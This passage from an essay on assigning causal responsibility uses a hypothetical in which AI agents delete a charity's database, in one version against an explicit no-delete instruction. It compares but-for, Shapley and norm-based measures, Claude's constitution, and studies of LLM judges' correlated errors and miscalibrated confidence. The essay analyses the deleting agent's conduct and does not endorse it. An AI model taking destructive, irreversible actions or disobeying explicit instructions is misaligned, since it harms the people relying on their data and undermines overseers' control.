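In another version of the case, two agents send delete commands at the same moment, and either command alone would have destroyed the data. The access and the missing backup count as fixed background. In the last version, only agent 1 has instructions not to delete anything.

| Standard | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause |
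| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Normality measure, no rule | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Normality measure, agent 1 broke a rule | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Panel votes, no rule | 50 | 50 |
| Panel votes, agent 1 broke a rule | 64 | 36 |

The rule-breaker now counts as much *less* of a cause under the normality measure. People's ratings in experiments shift in the same direction, but by less. The invented votes are based on the assumption that reviewers who have to name somebody would treat the rule-breaker as more of a cause, which is plausible but untested.

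The order of the commands in the log could also change the answer. If agent 1's command ran first, agent 2's responsibility is 0. Agent 1's responsibility stays at 1/2 if the analysis rules out the odd scenario in which agent 2's command would have failed for no reason, and otherwise rises to 1. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in the case of Suzy's and Billy's rocks.

If the access and the missing backup count as contributors again, their Shapley shares are 5/12 each, and each agent's is 1/12. Adding a second careless agent therefore halves the agents' combined share, from 1/3 to 1/6. The share falls because the loss now depends less on either agent, but few people would accept this as a way to divide a bill.

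### The case for copying people

*Cause and Norm* gives the main argument for a judge that is sensitive to norms, which is that abnormal events are usually the right ones to change. One reason is that such changes tend to work in other cases too. If a reviewer rejects a paper because he objects to the word "and", either a different reviewer or fewer "and"s would have prevented the rejection, but only a different reviewer will help with most future papers.

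In the version without a rule, the measure ranks the missing backup first, as a sensible engineer would. Turning on backups would protect the charity against disk failures, attackers and careless people as well as this agent. Taking away the agent's write access would protect the charity only against this agent, and would leave the addresses uncorrected.

Rules also let people work without checking on each other. In the story of the factory machine that nobody oiled, Jane could have prevented the breakdown by doing Lauren's job, but she would have had to coordinate with Lauren or learn to inspect the machine. It is simpler for each to do her own job. Similarly, an engineer who has forbidden deletions should be able to grant write access without worrying about them. An agent that ignores an explicit instruction will probably cause trouble in other systems too, so it makes sense for the judge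 to name the agent as the cause.

A judge that uses "cause" in a purely structural sense will also mislead readers who understand the word in its everyday sense, unless it explains the term each time. A manager who reads that the engineer's decision "caused" the loss will probably conclude that the engineer did something wrong. And people who followed the rules will reasonably object to a review process that treats them exactly like those who didn't.

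*Cause and Norm* admits that ordinary judgments don't always pick out the best fix. It contrasts its view with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal that the party who caused a harm is the one who could have avoided it most cheaply. By Calabresi's standard, a charity that could have turned on its backups in five minutes might still be the cause, whatever it had told the agent.

### The case against

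A judge that names only the most abnormal event can hide the conditions that made it dangerous. On an ordinary day, working backups, no write access and no delete command each protect the data, and each has a responsibility of 1/3 for its survival. Chockler and Halpern interpret such a value as a measure of robustness, since the data would survive the failure of any two protections. By the time the agent sent its command, the other two were already gone. If the judge can name only one cause and the agent broke a rule, the charity will learn that the agent disobeyed, but not that for a month a single mistake could have destroyed the data.

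An AI judge that copied people's judgments would also copy their wish to blame. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* describes a story in which a man fires at a shooting range while a woman hikes nearby. A wild boar startles her, and she tumbles down a hill into the path of the bullet. In one version, the range forbids food and drink, and the man has brought crisps and a soft drink. Participants rated him as more of a cause in that version, by 0.57 or 0.76 standard deviations depending on the order of the questions.

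The experiment tested a possible defense, that a man who ignores small rules seems careless and so an accident was more foreseeable. Participants who judged foreseeability before they learned of the injury showed no significant difference whether or not he had broken the rule. Only those who already knew about the injury found it more foreseeable when he had. In two of the other experiments, blame statistically accounted for the whole effect of the rule on causal ratings. That fits the view that blame comes first, but participants gave both ratings at about the same time, so the analysis can't establish the order. If the charity's agent had also broken a rule about naming log files, a judge that copied people might rank its deletion higher for that reason alone.

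The hardest objection to answer seems to be that whoever writes the rules can decide who is the cause. Since the ranking depends only on p, one sentence in a prompt moved the top cause from the charity's missing backup to the agent. That sentence made the data safer only if the agent was likely to obey it. The agent's vendor can respond with a contract term requiring customers to keep backups. If that lowers p for the missing backup to 0.01, its strength rises to 0.99 and it ranks first again. Large companies write more rules than their customers or contractors do, and they can write them with future disputes in mind.

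A judge could reduce this problem by counting only rules that were relevant to the harm, known to whoever broke them and reasonable to expect someone to follow. Deciding which rules qualify takes judgment. When people saw two versions of a story side by side, irrelevant rules lost most of their influence. An operator could run a similar check by giving the judge the same record with and without the rule and asking it to justify any difference in its answers.

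On balance, sensitivity to norms is useful when the reader wants to know what to fix first, provided the judge also lists the other causes. It is a poor basis for deciding who pays or whether an incident must be reported. There is no good reason to copy the reversal for redundant causes in either setting, because it would favour an agent that broke a rule over one that broke none.

### Direct and distant causes in Claude's constitution

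An existing model may not be a neutral starting point for a judge. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, direct harms are generally worse than harms that happen through someone else's free actions. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Claude should also hold itself to a higher standard for actions nobody asked it to take, just as a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions.

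When Claude weighs a possible harm, relevant factors include whether it would be the proximate cause, how much difference its action would make, and whether someone had deceived it. Under the constitution, it is still "not good to be a distal cause of harm". If someone gives Claude false information to get its help, at least part of the responsibility shifts to that person.

In the charity's case, these principles assign most of the responsibility to the agent, because it deleted the database directly and without instructions. The engineer would bear some of it if they had falsely described the database as a test copy. With two agents, the principles conflict, since each agent is a direct cause but makes no difference to the outcome. The constitution leaves such conflicts to Claude's judgment.

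These principles are meant to help a model decide what to do. Emphasising direct harm is reasonable for that purpose, because an agent has the most control over its own actions. But an investigator looking back at an incident also needs to know the distant causes. Anthropic describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, so a judge built on Claude might also emphasise direct harm when judging others. There seems to be no published test of this.

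One passage might instead make such a judge too lenient. Under it, Claude need not act as if it were the last line of defence against misuse, because it can rely on others to have their own safeguards. A judge that applied this to accidents too might excuse the agent for assuming that backups existed. Anthropic was stricter with its own models after the security tests that reached real systems, saying that Claude should behave acceptably even if other protections fail.

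### What to do when people are split

Without the rule, 38 of the 100 imaginary reviewers name the deletion as the cause, 35 the missing backup and 27 the access, so the database is a split case. The simplest policy is to give the most common answer. This is also easy to score, but a real review would never have 100 reviewers. If three are drawn at random from this pool, a majority will name the deletion 32% of the time, the missing backup 28% and the access 18%. In the remaining 22%, all three will disagree. With so few reviewers, the official cause would depend mostly on which ones were chosen.

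Another policy is to have the judge predict how a pool of experts would divide, as Lail (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*. The paper scores the judge by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. A judge that predicts 50, 30 and 20% for the charity's case has an error of 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 2. A judge that puts 100% on the deletion has an error of 1.24, even though it picked the most popular answer.

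It would be convenient to estimate the distribution by asking several AI judges to vote, but their votes are poor evidence about people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using items that 100 people had labelled. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

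Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On one dataset it was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they still differed from the human majority 9% of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But that doesn't help someone who wants to know how people would split. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found that judges resemble each other more than they resemble people, and that further training did not close the gap. It concludes that ratings from several humans are still necessary.

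Even an accurate distribution doesn't explain the disagreement. A better starting point is to replace "What caused the loss?" with separate questions about dependence, rules and blame:

| | Deletion | Write access | Missing backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the loss depend on it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it break a relevant rule? | Only if the charity had forbidden deletions | No, but correcting addresses doesn't require permission to delete | Yes, if it was someone's job to turn the backups on |
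| Is anyone to blame? | Depends on what the agent knew and should have checked | Depends on what the engineer knew about the backups | Depends on whether anyone knew they were off |

Everyone on the panel can agree on the first row, and a regulator who applies a but-for test may need little more than that. The second row leaves open who was responsible for the backups, but someone can find that out.

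The third row leaves the most room for disagreement, and Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame can help explain why. They define an agent's degree of blame as the responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. If the agent thought there was a 5% chance that the backups were off, its degree of blame for the permanent loss is 0.05. If it should have checked, and a check would have shown that they were off, its degree of blame is 1. Two reviewers who seem to disagree about the cause may actually disagree about whether an agent must check for backups before it deletes anything. The charity can write a rule to settle that question for future cases, but the rule shouldn't count against the agent in this one.

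Separate questions take more work, and reviewers may still disagree about blame. The remaining policy is to pass the case to a human. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that judges only when it is confident enough and otherwise consults a stronger model. The system can guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people, and on one set of chatbot comparisons it guaranteed more than 80% agreement while still judging almost 80% of the cases. A stronger model would not help in the database case, because no single answer can match more than 38% of the panel.

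The guarantee also depends on measuring confidence well, and a model's stated confidence can be worthless. In an experiment by Lail, a model read descriptions of 500 weighted dice and predicted how they would fall. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, but only 15 when the description almost revealed the answer and its predictions were nearly perfect.

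Lail recommends asking experts to label cases where the judge lacks information, not cases where experts themselves disagree, because more labels reduce only the uncertainty that comes from missing information. On a set of real human disagreements, with the same number of labels, this removed 83% more error than ranking cases by total uncertainty. But choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels did about as well.

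That advice is sound for deciding where to spend a labelling budget, but an incident review has another reason to involve a human. If the charity wants to dismiss its engineer or sue the agent's vendor, a person has to make that decision and answer for it, however well the judge predicts disagreement among experts. That person should see the separate answers and the range of opinion before seeing the judge's preferred cause, because a confident suggestion can sway human reviewers too.
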